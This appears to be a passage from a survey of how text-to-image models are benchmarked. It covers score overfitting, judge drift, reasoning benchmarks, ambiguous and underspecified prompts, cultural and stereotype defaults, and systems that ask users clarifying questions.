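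Training on two scores at once takes some care, because the score that varies more from picture to picture will dominate a simple sum. Ban and colleagues therefore put both on the same scale first. For each picture they calculated

$$A=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where r_k is the picture's result on score k, w_k is the weight of that score, and μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation over all the pictures made for the same prompt. With this method, FLUX.1-dev improved by 10.5% on faithfulness and by 3.5% on PickScore, an older preference model. Training on faithfulness alone had given only 6.8%, and had lowered PickScore by 2.5%. This was an easier case than HPSv3, though, since training on PickScore alone had cost FLUX.1-dev just 1.1% of its faithfulness.

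Other developers have used GenEval's detector as the training score. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, studied a public version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium whose GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 this way. If GenEval fails at least 19% of Gemini's correct pictures, a flawless model with Gemini's style would score no more than 0.81. To reach 0.95, a model has to be accurate and also draw objects in a way that the detector recognises.

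Even so, much of the improvement was real. Bhatnagar wrote 398 new prompts, with harder combinations and unfamiliar objects, and had people check the results. On prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another, a single picture from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. The original model produced at least one correct picture in eight attempts for only 52% of these prompts.

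The detector nevertheless overstated the trained model's advantage. In one test, Bhatnagar compared a single picture from the trained model with the best of 16 from the original, as chosen by a vision-language model. People rated the trained model 5.5 points ahead. A detector similar to the one used in training gave it almost twice that lead, because it missed more of the original model's correct pictures. A vision-language model used as the judge showed no difference.

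All of Bhatnagar's prompts follow GenEval's templates, as the training prompts did, so these results don't show whether the skill carries over to requests that people write themselves. Other evidence suggests that it often doesn't. Zeng and colleagues note that many open models are fine-tuned on BLIP3o-60K, a dataset that an earlier study found to raise scores significantly on GenEval but not on other benchmarks. In their own comparison, a version of BLIP3o-NEXT trained on the GenEval score has the highest GenEval score, 0.90. On PRISM-Bench, which covers prompt following and aesthetics, it gets 57.5, while FLUX.1-dev gets 65.1 despite a GenEval score of only 0.66. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on the benchmark, but a buyer who chose between them by GenEval score would have picked the worse one for PRISM-Bench's prompts.

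A system can also optimise for a score without any training. EPIC makes or edits up to 32 pictures per prompt until its own checks pass, which raised its underlying model's GenEval 2 score from 34.2 to 71.5. Mun and colleagues had 25 volunteers compare EPIC's pictures with ordinary single attempts on DrawBench. Counting ties as half, the volunteers favoured EPIC 54.1% of the time on how well the picture matched the prompt and 51.3% on quality, and neither result is statistically significant. DrawBench tests different things, so this doesn't cast doubt on the GenEval 2 result, but it does show that doubling a benchmark score may bring little improvement that people notice on other prompts.

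GenEval 2 is already becoming a training set too. Li and colleagues trained their monkey-counting models on 400 of its 800 prompts and tested them on the other 400. Separating the halves is good practice, but both use the same templates and 40 objects. Scores from models trained this way aren't comparable with scores from models that weren't trained on the benchmark's prompts.

### What it costs to keep a benchmark useful

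The most direct remedy is to repeat the human audit regularly, as Kamath and colleagues recommend. An audit of this size would cost about $23,000 at the $3 per picture that Ghosh and colleagues paid in 2023, and its results would apply only to the models it included.

An audit is more informative if it reports false passes and false failures separately. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark about negation, does this for 600 pictures. People accepted 34.3% of them and the automatic judge accepted 36.8%. These rates are close because the judge's 31 false failures offset most of its 46 false passes. However, the judge rejected about 15% of the pictures that people accepted. If image models improve until 95% of their pictures are correct, and the judge's error rates stay the same, it will accept only about 81%. *NegT2IBench* describes false failures as rare, and they are rare enough for today's models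 on these prompts, but the benchmark is likely to drift in the same way as GenEval.

A vision-language model that replaces the detector can also become outdated. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of the Qwen judge model with VQAScore, which asks a single question about the whole prompt. Each judge matched human judgments well on image models released before it and less well on later ones. Newer image models may also make subtler mistakes, which would cause the same pattern. Asking about each requirement separately, as Soft-TIFA does, reduced the decline.

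They also recommend open judge models over commercial ones such as GPT-4o, which the provider can change or withdraw at any time. Anyone can rerun an open judge years later and get the same score. But a judge that never changes becomes outdated, and after an upgrade, old and new scores can't be compared unless someone has kept the old pictures and scores them again.

A second judge of a different kind can reveal errors that a single judge would miss. Bhatnagar used a detector and a vision-language model and counted a picture as correct only if both accepted it. By that rule, the trained model led the best of 16 by 9.3 points, while people put the lead at 5.5 and 6.5 points in two checks. Requiring both judges to agree lets through fewer wrong pictures but rejects more correct ones. Disagreement between the judges was useful mainly as a warning, and people had to settle the question. Three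 people supplied 6,371 labels for the study.

New prompts help with both saturation and leakage. *Boogu-Image-0.1* relies on Qwen-Image-Bench partly because the benchmark appeared after the team had finished developing its text-to-image model, so they couldn't have tuned the model to it. This safeguard is easy and convincing, but it works only once for each benchmark.

GenOlympiad, released in October 2026, aims for prompts that the best models still fail. Hu and colleagues wrote 801 of them with the help of AI, in nine groups that include large quantities, physical consistency and symbolic notation. Many have only one really hard requirement, such as a compass needle that points towards the setting sun. Scoring works as follows:

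1. A vision-language model answers easy questions about the picture, such as whether there are many dice. If any answer is no, the score is zero.
2. For most of the hard questions, software draws boxes or lines on the picture, for example around each die or along the compass needle. A vision-language model checks whether they are in the right place, and the software tries again if they aren't.
3. A fixed program counts the boxes, adds up the numbers or checks whether the lines meet.
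4. If the software can't place the boxes or lines after several attempts, the task doesn't count towards that model's score.

Gemini 3 Pro Image leads the image models, with 23.9% of its scored tasks completely right. OpenAI's models have improved with each release, from 5.2% for GPT Image 1 to 14.9% for GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, so the benchmark can still measure progress.

Leaving out tasks that the software can't score avoids guesswork, but it gives each model a slightly different test. It can also favour bad pictures. The boxes may fail because objects are tiny or overlap, but they may also fail because the picture doesn't contain what the program expects, and then the average leaves out a real failure. The easy questions should catch many of these pictures first.

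The larger drawback is that the prompts are further from what most people ask for. Hu and colleagues chose requirements that software can verify and avoided subjective ones such as style. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that draws each picture by writing code for a web page, has the highest score on GenOlympiad, 40.5%. Its pictures follow the prompts more exactly than those of any image model in the test, but they are less attractive.

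## Prompts that imply more than they say

The prompt for 23 dice that add up to 131 leaves the model to work out which numbers to show. Other prompts leave out the main subject. In one example from *GenDAG* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three stones lie in a puddle on a lawn, a scarf hangs on a fence post, and the user wants the scene before it melted. The right picture shows a snowman, which the prompt never mentions.

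A checklist based only on the prompt's wording can score the wrong picture as correct for this prompt. Qwen-Image-2.1, an open model, drew the melted remains, including the stones and scarf. GEMS, a system that checks its own pictures, correctly inferred that there should be a snowman, but it drew one scarf on the snowman and another on the fence. One of its yes/no questions was whether a red scarf hung over the post, so the second scarf counted as a success.

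Several benchmarks now test this kind of inference. Their prompts imply an answer that most people would accept, such as the outcome of a physical process, a historical fact or the solution to a puzzle.

### Working backwards from the answer

Researchers write such a prompt by deciding what the picture should show, then implying it without naming it. *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompt "Einstein's favorite musical instrument", for which the picture should show a violin.

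Prompts that have only one good answer are hard to find. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *R2I-Bench*, told GPT-4o to write prompts that each had a unique answer and did not reveal it, and it produced about 3,200. GPT-4o also wrote a caption describing each correct picture and an explanation of the reasoning, which became the basis for the checklist. Experts then removed prompts that had no drawable picture or no unique answer, leaving only about 800. They used these as models for further prompts and ended up with 3,068.

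*Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark T2I-CoReBench. One of its puzzles shows each step from prompt to checklist. The picture should show a red, a blue and a green robot, each holding a hammer, a scanner or a wrench. One robot always lies and the other two always tell the truth. Only the liar has an antenna. The red robot says that it has the wrench and blue has the hammer. Blue says it has the scanner, and green says that red is lying.

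1. If blue were the liar, red and green would both be truthful. But green says that red is lying, so this is impossible.
2. If green were the liar, red and blue would both be truthful, and blue would hold both the hammer and the scanner. This is impossible too.
3. So red is the liar and has the antenna. Blue really does have the scanner. Red doesn't have the wrench, so it must have the hammer.

The checklist covers only this solution. Its items include whether red has an antenna, whether blue and green have none, whether red holds the hammer and whether blue holds the scanner. The judge model doesn't need to solve the puzzle, which removes one source of error.

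However, a model can score about 50% without solving the puzzle. If it draws no antennas and assigns the tools at random, it passes two of the three antenna questions and, on average, a third of the tool questions.

### Composition and reasoning in T2I-CoReBench

T2I-CoReBench has 1,080 prompts and 13,536 checklist questions. Li and colleagues divide it into 12 dimensions of 90 prompts each. Four dimensions test composition, meaning content that the prompt states: many objects, many attributes of one object, many relations, and lettering. The other eight test reasoning:

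- **Deductive:** solving puzzles, predicting the results of actions, applying an imaginary rule, and following a procedure to its end.
- **Inductive:** extending a pattern from examples, and carrying an analogy over to a new subject.
- **Abductive:** filling in unstated common knowledge, and reconstructing an earlier event from clues.

Three language models drafted the prompts and checklists, and five PhD students corrected them over three rounds. The 2026 version of the study covers 38 image models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. These are some of the results:

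| Model | Composition | Reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 89.7 | 82.7 | 7.0 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 88.3 | 71.3 | 17.0 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 85.5 | 74.6 | 10.9 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 84.7 | 54.2 | 30.5 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 83.7 | 51.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 80.6 | 73.6 | 7.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 41.5 | 35.9 | 5.6 |

FLUX.2-dev, an open model, nearly matches GPT Image 1.5 on composition but scores 20 points lower on reasoning. Part of this difference may come from components outside the image model, since commercial services often have a language model process the prompt first.

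The open models' reasoning scores also overstate how well they reason. For two of the dimensions, Li and colleagues separate things that should change from things that should stay the same. In the dimension about the results of actions, Qwen-Image-2512 got 88.3% of the unaffected things right but only 20.9% of the consequences, while Gemini 3 Pro Image got 88.9% and 69.8%. A model that draws the starting scene without the results of the action will pass most questions about what should stay the same.

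The judge is less well tested on reasoning. Li and colleagues compared its answers with people's only on the four composition dimensions, where it averaged 81% when right and wrong details counted equally. They argue that reasoning questions involve the same objects, attributes and relations. That is plausible for a question about a robot with a hammer, but less certain for one about whether a matchstick looks charred.

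Models have improved quickly. In September 2025, the best reasoning score among the 27 models listed on the project page of T2I-CoReBench (2025) was 73.6. Bai and colleagues' results from November 2026 use a different judge, Qwen3.5-9B, and give GPT Image 2 a score of 94.9 for composition and 78.7 for reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro Image scores 93.8 and 80.5. The gap between Gemini's two scores is 13 points with this judge but 7 with the earlier one, so it depends a lot on which judge is used.

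Scores on single dimensions can be even less stable. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports another run of Qwen-Image. Its composition average is almost the same as the one Li and colleagues reported, 78.5 against 78.0, but its lettering score is 65.0, where they found 85.5.

### WISE, R2I-Bench and T2I-ReasonBench

Three other benchmarks use shorter prompts and usually require fewer reasoning steps. *T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third.

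| | WISE | R2I-Bench | T2I-ReasonBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 3,068 | 900 |
| What the model must infer | Facts about culture, time, space and science | Seven kinds of reasoning, with nearly half the prompts on mathematics or logic | Idioms, the content of a design, unnamed people and things, scientific outcomes |
| Example | The plant people often give on Mother's Day | A bitten apple after more than a week in the air | A joke that "breaks the ice" at a meeting |
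| Scoring | Ratings for correctness, realism and beauty | Weighted questions, with reasoning counting most | Questions on reasoning, stated details and image quality |
| Best score in the paper, out of 100 | 70 (BAGEL, reasoning in text first) | 77 (GPT Image 1) | 90.3 (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) |

These scores don't show which benchmark is hardest, because the papers tested different models and scored them differently. The original WISE score is

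$$\text{WiScore}=\frac{0.7\,C+0.2\,R+0.1\,A}{2}$$

where C, R and A are ratings from 0 to 2 for correctness, realism and aesthetic quality. A beautiful, realistic picture of the wrong plant gets 0.30. Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 0.32, which is hardly better.

A newer version, WISE Verified, scores only whether the picture gets the knowledge right. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) gives Qwen-Image 51.0 on this version, compared with 62 on the original, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The same paper reports 87.6 for Gemini 3 Pro Image and 91.5 for its own image model when GPT-6 plans the work, so the best systems have solved most of WISE. On T2I-ReasonBench, even 2025 models had little room left to improve. R2I-Bench's top score also comes from a 2025 model, so it reveals little about current models.

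Models still have plenty of room to improve on harder tests. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), a benchmark of natural-science illustrations, scores content stated in the prompt separately from content the model has to add by reasoning. GPT Image 2 scores highest on both, with 0.664 for stated content and only 0.334 for added content.

### Missing knowledge and failed drawing

A wrong picture can mean that the model didn't know what to draw, or that it knew but couldn't draw it. If a picture is right only when both steps succeed, then

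$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{infers the answer})\times P(\text{draws it, given the answer})$$

Researchers can separate failures of inference from failures of drawing by putting the answer in the prompt. The probability of a correct inference is then close to 1, and most of the remaining errors are failures of drawing. Niu and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o replace the Mother's Day prompt with "Carnation". The other three teams also had language models rewrite their prompts. The table gives all scores out of 100.

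| Benchmark | Image model | Original prompts | Answer spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32 | 50 |
| WISE | Qwen-Image | 62 | 88 |
| R2I-Bench | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 45 | 58 |
| T2I-ReasonBench | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 52.0 | 74.1 |
| T2I-ReasonBench | Qwen-Image | 67.8 | 83.3 |
| T2I-ReasonBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 90.3 | 89.9 |
| T2I-CoReBench, reasoning | Qwen-Image | 49.3 | 72.7 |
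| T2I-CoReBench, reasoning | GPT Image 1 | 69.0 | 79.9 |
| T2I-CoReBench, reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 73.6 | 78.2 |

Most of Qwen-Image's difficulty was in inferring what the prompts implied. Its reasoning score on T2I-CoReBench started 29 points below its composition score and ended 5 points below. GPT Image 1's gap disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gained much less, presumably because it was already making most of these inferences.

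Rewriting can also help by making a prompt longer. Zeng and colleagues found that repeating a short prompt improved their model's pictures. Added length can't explain the gains on WISE, where a rewrite like "Carnation" is shorter than the original, and it is unlikely to matter much on T2I-CoReBench, whose prompts already average 170 tokens.

Image models sometimes draw the wrong picture even when the prompt states what to draw. Given a prompt from GPT-4o describing a waterfall that flows upwards, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew it flowing down. It also failed to draw nineteen brown dogs and seventeen grey ones, a request that needs no inference. One prompt in T2I-CoReBench describes a street where every vehicle has square wheels. Image models kept drawing round ones, even after OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the prompt. The original prompt already stated the rule, so this was a drawing failure,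 although Li and colleagues count it under reasoning.

Hu and colleagues found that rewriting GenOlympiad's hidden-calculation prompts raised the score from 6.5% to 55.8%. If the rewriter always got the answer right, these scores suggest that the image model could draw an answer it was given roughly 56% of the time, but worked out the answer itself only about 12% of the time (6.5 divided by 55.8). If the rewriter made mistakes, the true figure is below 12%. Rewriting didn't help on spatial prompts, which suggests that the main problem there is drawing.

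A model can also have the necessary knowledge but not use it. Qwen-Image processes its prompts with a language model, Qwen2.5-VL. Sun and colleagues had that language model describe what each picture should show, and scored the descriptions on the same checklists as the pictures. On idioms, the descriptions scored 70.2 out of 90 and Qwen-Image's pictures scored 53.1. Qwen-Image could draw these scenes when GPT-4o described them, so neither a lack of knowledge nor a lack of drawing skill explains the whole gap. They conclude that the image generator uses keywords from the language model but not the meaning the language model could have worked out.

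They call the text score a theoretical upper limit for the pictures, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Image exceeded it on idioms, scoring 80.1 for its pictures and 76.7 for its descriptions. The open models' pictures, however, scored well below their descriptions in all four areas.

One remedy is to have the model reason in text before it draws. This raised the WISE score of BAGEL, an open model that handles both text and images, from 0.52 to 0.70, close to the 0.73 it got when GPT-4o supplied the answers. On T2I-CoReBench, BAGEL's reasoning score rose from 34.1 to 41.9, but its composition score fell from 46.4 to 39.6, which is a poor trade for users if objects they named go missing. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning text left out things the prompt had stated.

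In Bai and colleagues' GenDAG, a language model plans the steps for each prompt, searches the web for facts if necessary, writes a detailed prompt, and checks the picture against both stated and inferred requirements. The image model stays the same.

| System | WISE Verified | T2I-CoReBench, all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 45.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 with its own prompt rewriting | 71.3 | 73.4 |
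| Qwen-Image-2.1 with GenDAG | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 88.1 | 84.9 |
| GPT Image 2 | 82.6 | 84.1 |
| GPT Image 2 with GenDAG | 89.3 | 91.6 |

Qwen-Image-2.1 could evidently draw most of what WISE requires when given a good enough description. But some of the improvement comes from selection rather than better knowledge, because GenDAG can make several pictures and keep the one that passes the most checks.

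With GenDAG, GPT Image 2's reasoning score on T2I-CoReBench rises from 78.7 to 89.5, 6 points below its composition score. It improves most on logic puzzles, from 69.7 to 97.9, and on reconstructing events from clues, from 55.1 to 80.5. Late-2026 systems can therefore close much of the gap between reasoning and composition, but GPT Image 2 doesn't do so without GenDAG.

### Who decides what a prompt implies

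These benchmarks measure intent more closely than a literal checklist does. If someone describes the remains of a snowman but wants the scene before it melted, an image of a puddle will disappoint them. Inferring the intact snowman relies on knowledge that the user and the model can share, so a judge can check the inference without knowing the user.

The benchmark's author still decides which inferences count, and some are more certain than others. One T2I-CoReBench prompt describes a vet listening to a nervous terrier's heartbeat, with a prepared syringe on the counter behind them. The checklist covers whether the vet is using a stethoscope, which nearly everyone would expect, and whether the syringe is still capped, which many people who wanted this picture wouldn't care about.

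In another prompt, a chain reaction ends with a marble rolling into a beaker of red water that stands on white paper. The checklist requires red splashes on the paper. In the example answer that Li and colleagues gave to their prompt rewriter, the beaker overflows and the water spreads across the paper. Both are reasonable guesses, but the marble could also roll in gently and spill nothing.

This may be why, on T2I-CoReBench, rewriting prompts to spell out the answer raised Qwen-Image's score by 44 points for logic puzzles but only 10 points for unstated common knowledge. A good language model can find a puzzle's one solution, but with the vet it has to guess which of many plausible details are on the checklist.

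Researchers can reduce the guesswork by making prompts more precise. Sun and colleagues first tried "A rubber duck and a metal ball in a water tank", expecting the duck to float and the ball to sink. But in a small tank the ball might rest on top of the duck and hold it under. Their final version specifies a large tank, still water, separate starting places and a stable equilibrium. These details make a wrong picture much better evidence of a failure to reason, but they also make the prompt less like something a user would type. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some of their prompts may still allow several plausible pictures.

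The most realistic of these tasks may be the design prompts in T2I-ReasonBench, such as one for an infographic about online risks for children aged 9 to 16. Sun and colleagues started from 200 real designs and used a vision-language model to infer the purpose of each. The prompt gives only that purpose, so the image model has to choose the content and layout. The three commercial models they tested all scored about 94 on these prompts. However, GPT-5.1 generated the scoring questions, so a high score means that the infographic contains what those questions check for, which might not be what the person who commissioned the original wanted.

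The PhD students who reviewed T2I-CoReBench worked from finished checklists, and it is easier to agree that a syringe should have a cap than to think of the cap yourself. A stronger check would show each prompt to people who haven't seen the checklist and ask them to list what the picture must contain. Researchers could then score only the details that most people listed, which would probably include the stethoscope but not the cap.

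## When only the user knows what was meant

Nearly everyone who reads the prompt about the stones and the scarf would accept a snowman, so an outside judge can score the picture. Many prompts have no such agreed answer. When Yu and colleagues asked Parti for "a soccer ball flying over a bat", it drew baseball bats. A user who meant the animal would have typed the same words as one who meant the sports equipment but would reject those pictures, so no single score can be right for both.

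A faithfulness judge would probably pass either kind of bat, because both fit the text. That is reasonable for one picture, but a judge who scores each picture separately gives full marks both to a model that always draws baseball bats and to one that draws each kind half the time. If half of all users want the animal, the first model will disappoint them however often they try. With the second, a batch of four pictures has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of including the kind the user wanted.

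Adding words to the prompt can settle some of these cases, but even a user who notices the ambiguity may not be able to remove it. Yu and colleagues got the animal by describing its features, and got Lincoln cars instead of statues of Abraham Lincoln by adding "car" or "SUV". But when they asked for an astronomer marrying a star, Parti drew a star from the night sky, even when they changed "star" to "movie star". A longer prompt that mentioned the star's white dress still produced some couples with the cosmos behind them.

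Most gaps between a prompt and what the user meant don't involve double meanings. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from 1995 in which two people explain what they mean by "city scene". Arthur means skyscrapers, cars and smog, while Beth means landscaped green areas with colourful people milling about. Knowing the definition of "city scene" wouldn't help a model choose between them.

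### What models add unasked

Researchers can measure a model's stylistic habits by giving several models the same prompts. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with four leading open models, using prompts based on 1,000 categories of objects and animals. Vision-language models described the style and background of each picture, and a simple classifier then used the words of the description to predict which model had made the picture. It was right 66% to 69% of the time from the style descriptions and 71% to 72% from the background descriptions, compared with 25% by chance. HiDream-O1-Dev's backgrounds typically had windows and brick, FLUX.2-dev's had warm tones, HunyuanImage 3.0's had sunlight, and Qwen-Image-2512's had dark and green tones.

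These words only mark contrasts among the four models, so "dark" means darker than the other three. Still, someone who imagines a bright kitchen and doesn't mention the light will do better with some of these models than with others, and a faithfulness score won't show which. These tendencies may come partly from the standing instruction that some systems combine with every prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) prints Qwen-Image's instruction, which calls for the colour, shape, size and texture of "the objects and background", even if the user didn't mention a background.

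Defaults can also change when a developer replaces a model with a faster version. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, compared 14 such pairs. They generated 64 pictures per model for each of 192 combinations of an object and a prompt template, had a vision-language model name the object's colour, and calculated how far apart the two sets of colours were:

$$\text{distance}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \big|P_{\text{old}}(k)-P_{\text{new}}(k)\big|$$

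Here P(k) is the share of pictures with colour k. After Yin and colleagues subtracted the distance expected by chance, the averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. At 0.30, roughly three in ten pictures would have to change colour to restore the old mix. No single picture is wrong, because the prompts don't specify a colour. Changes in CLIP score, predicted aesthetic quality and PickScore each explained less than 5% of the variation in these shifts. Naming the colour in the prompt removed 74% to 90% of the difference in the five pairs where they tried it, so users who know in advance that the colour matters to them can mostly avoid the shift.

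### Weddings, greetings and family meals

Cultural setting is harder to handle because people often leave out what seems obvious to them. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) contains 983 prompts about greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and important dates in ten countries. One describes a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding, without mentioning the sacred fire or the priest. Four models each made one picture per prompt. Three people who had grown up in the prompt's country then rated how well each picture showed both what the prompt stated and what the setting implied.

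The raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. Among those ratings, 68% involved something stated and 49% something unstated, with some involving both. These are about 30% and 22% of all ratings. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two thirds of the comments concerned stated content, while in Japan and Iran only about a third did. A benchmark that checks only stated content would miss more of what bothers Japanese and Iranian users.

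A model could learn that a Hindu wedding usually has a fire, much as it could learn what the stones and scarf imply. But people who grew up in the same country still often disagreed about the pictures. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 for how well a picture matched its prompt, and the rank correlation between raters was 0.38. Nayak and colleagues say that automatic metrics correlate poorly with these ratings, and the best two reached only 0.30 and 0.31. Those correlations aren't far below the 0.38 between raters, though, so much of the problem seems to be disagreement among people.

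They also had a language model add missing cultural details to 200 of the lowest-scoring prompts, which raised the score on one of those two metrics from 7.3 to 8.4. Nobody from the ten countries rated the new pictures, so it is unclear how much people there would like the change. Adding details this way also assumes the same kind of wedding for every user, including those whose families do things differently.

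### Who appears in the picture

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, studied whom models draw when the prompt leaves out attributes such as gender or race. They wrote three versions of each scene: one neutral, one naming the stereotypical attribute, and one naming the opposite. From 4,705 candidates, they kept 1,831 scenes for which Qwen-Image's pictures for the neutral version leaned towards the stereotype. Because the scenes were chosen for showing this bias, the results would be milder for prompts in general.

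In these scenes, Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of neutral pictures and the opposite in 5%. A judge model also rated four models' neutral pictures for stereotyping, from 0 to 5:

| Model | Pictures that matched the prompt | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 99.6% | 3.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 98.2% | 3.16 |
| Qwen-Image | 87.5% | 3.39 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 77.9% | 3.22 |

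The model that followed its prompts best also had the highest stereotype score. (Gemini returned no picture for 21% of the prompts, so its average covers a somewhat different set.) When a prompt asked for a bride and groom without mentioning race, all four models drew a white couple. The user may be content with that or may have pictured people who look like their own family, and the checklist gives the same score either way.

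Even an explicit request doesn't always produce the image the user wants. In scenes where all three of the pictures Qwen-Image made from neutral prompts showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. When Dai and colleagues asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", the model drew a man every time. An ordinary checklist can catch this failure, but only if the benchmark includes prompts that go against the model's defaults.

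### How much each missing detail matters

Even a complete list of the gaps in a prompt wouldn't show which ones the user cares about. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, describe a system that gives every unstated detail an importance score. In their example, a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the type of food matters more than the type of wood. Pranav M R and colleagues use nearly the same scene, but point out that if the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more than the food. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that people differ on which details matter, and say their system ignores these differences for simplicity.

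### How a cityscape became flowers

Some of what a user wants disappears while they are still writing the prompt. Yu and colleagues describe this process in detail for one prompt. They call it "growing the cherry tree", because the prompter doesn't just pick the best pictures but keeps rewording the request until the model produces some worth picking. The prompt developed roughly like this:

1. They started with two subjects, a sloth and a van, and added details to each. The van was to have a cityscape painted on it.
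2. They joined the two descriptions. The best picture was technically correct, by their account, but the van was out of view. The worst was "a confused mess".
3. They placed the sloth a few feet in front of the van. The pictures became cartoonish, and even the best one had the cityscape in the background instead of on the van.
4. They replaced the cityscape with flowers. Parti then produced a strong, photorealistic picture that matched the prompt.

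They also tried putting the van at the start of the prompt, but the sloth then had no quarterstaff in the best picture. No longer asking for a photograph fixed some problems of perspective, but the cityscape still wasn't on the van. An ink sketch worked after they again replaced the cityscape with flowers.

The prompt for the flower-painted van is now in PartiPrompts, and a model that draws the van correctly gets full credit. The prompt doesn't include the original request for a cityscape. That hardly matters here, because Yu and colleagues were exploring what Parti could do and had no client waiting for the picture. But they expect designers and artists to work the same way. A sightseeing company that wanted its city's skyline on the van would have ended up with flowers instead, even though the picture matched the final prompt.

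Adding "SUV" to the Lincoln prompt also changed the wording, but it kept what the user wanted and made it clearer. A log of prompts doesn't show whether a revision clarified the original wish or abandoned it because the model fell short. Someone who swaps "cat" for "dog" may also have changed their mind. A benchmark built from final prompts also hides later progress. If a new model can paint cityscapes on vans, testing it on the flower prompt won't show that.

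In a survey of 143 regular users by Hahn and colleagues, 55% said they were frequently or very frequently frustrated by the number of revisions they needed. To measure how much users compromise as they revise, researchers would need a record of what they wanted before they saw the first picture.

### Tests with a hidden target

Researchers can get such a record by making up the intent. Hahn and colleagues give a simulated user a target picture and a detailed caption. The system under test gets only a short prompt for the same picture and may ask 15 questions, which a language model answers from the caption. They then compare the final picture with the target. They tested three versions of their questioning system against an image model that drew directly from the short prompt. The table shows the version that did best on most automatic measures. The final column gives the share of cases in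 which human raters ranked its picture, out of four, closest to the target in content.

| Image set | Approach | Match with the caption | Similarity to the target | Ranked first for content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | Short prompt only | 0.30 | 0.52 | 18.4% |
| MS-COCO | After 15 questions | 0.78 | 0.66 | 29.7% |
| ImageInWords | Short prompt only | 0.37 | 0.52 | 21.5% |
| ImageInWords | After 15 questions | 0.66 | 0.59 | 24.4% |
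| DesignBench | Short prompt only | 0.35 | 0.54 | 12.7% |
| DesignBench | After 15 questions | 0.96 | 0.69 | 36.5% |

The automatically measured match with the caption improved greatly, partly because of the study's design. The questioning system received 15 answers that the comparison system didn't, and a longer first prompt might have closed much of the gap. Google's Gemini 1.5 models also generated both the DesignBench captions and the questions, and judged whether the pictures matched.

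Human raters saw a smaller improvement. Hahn and colleagues report that they preferred the questioning systems' pictures in more than 80% of cases, but three of the four pictures came from those systems. If all four had been equally good, one of those three would have come first 75% of the time. On ImageInWords, the version in the table came first for content about as often as chance would predict. For style, it came first in 37% to 64% of cases, compared with 3% to 16% for the short prompt alone. That is encouraging for someone like the card-night host, whose unstated wishes were largely about style.

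### Choosing which questions to ask

Asking 15 questions before every picture would annoy most users, so a system needs to know which questions are worth asking. Pranav M R and colleagues define the value of a question q as the improvement it should bring to the final picture y:

$$V(q)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}\big[U(y)\mid \text{answer}\big]\Big]-\max_y \mathbb{E}\big[U(y)\big]$$

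U(y) is how useful the picture is to the user. Suppose a system assigns a 60% chance to the card-night host wanting a photograph and a 40% chance to their wanting a painting, and suppose U(y) is 1 if the medium is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without asking, the system does best by choosing a photograph, which is right 60% of the time. After asking, it will always be right, so the question is worth 0.4. If the host doesn't care about the dogs' breeds, a question about them is worth nothing.

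A real system doesn't know these values, so Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to predict them. They took long descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewarded the model for the share of hidden details it recovered by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% with or without training, so training had improved its questions but not its guesses.

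The researchers then tested the model with 76 people. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The system then made one final picture. On a similarity scale where identical pictures score 1, this picture was closer to the photograph than the one from the person's first prompt by 0.016 with the trained model and by 0.009 with the untrained one. The difference is statistically reliable but small. People's first prompts had a median length of 74 words, which left fewer important details to recover than in the simulations.

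The study with people confirmed the simulations' prediction that training would help, but people didn't behave like the simulated users. In simulations where the models could decide when to stop, the trained model usually asked more questions than the untrained one. Real people answered fewer questions with the trained model, 2.8 per picture compared with 4.9 for the untrained one, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough, whereas the simulated users either answered everything or stopped at a random point.

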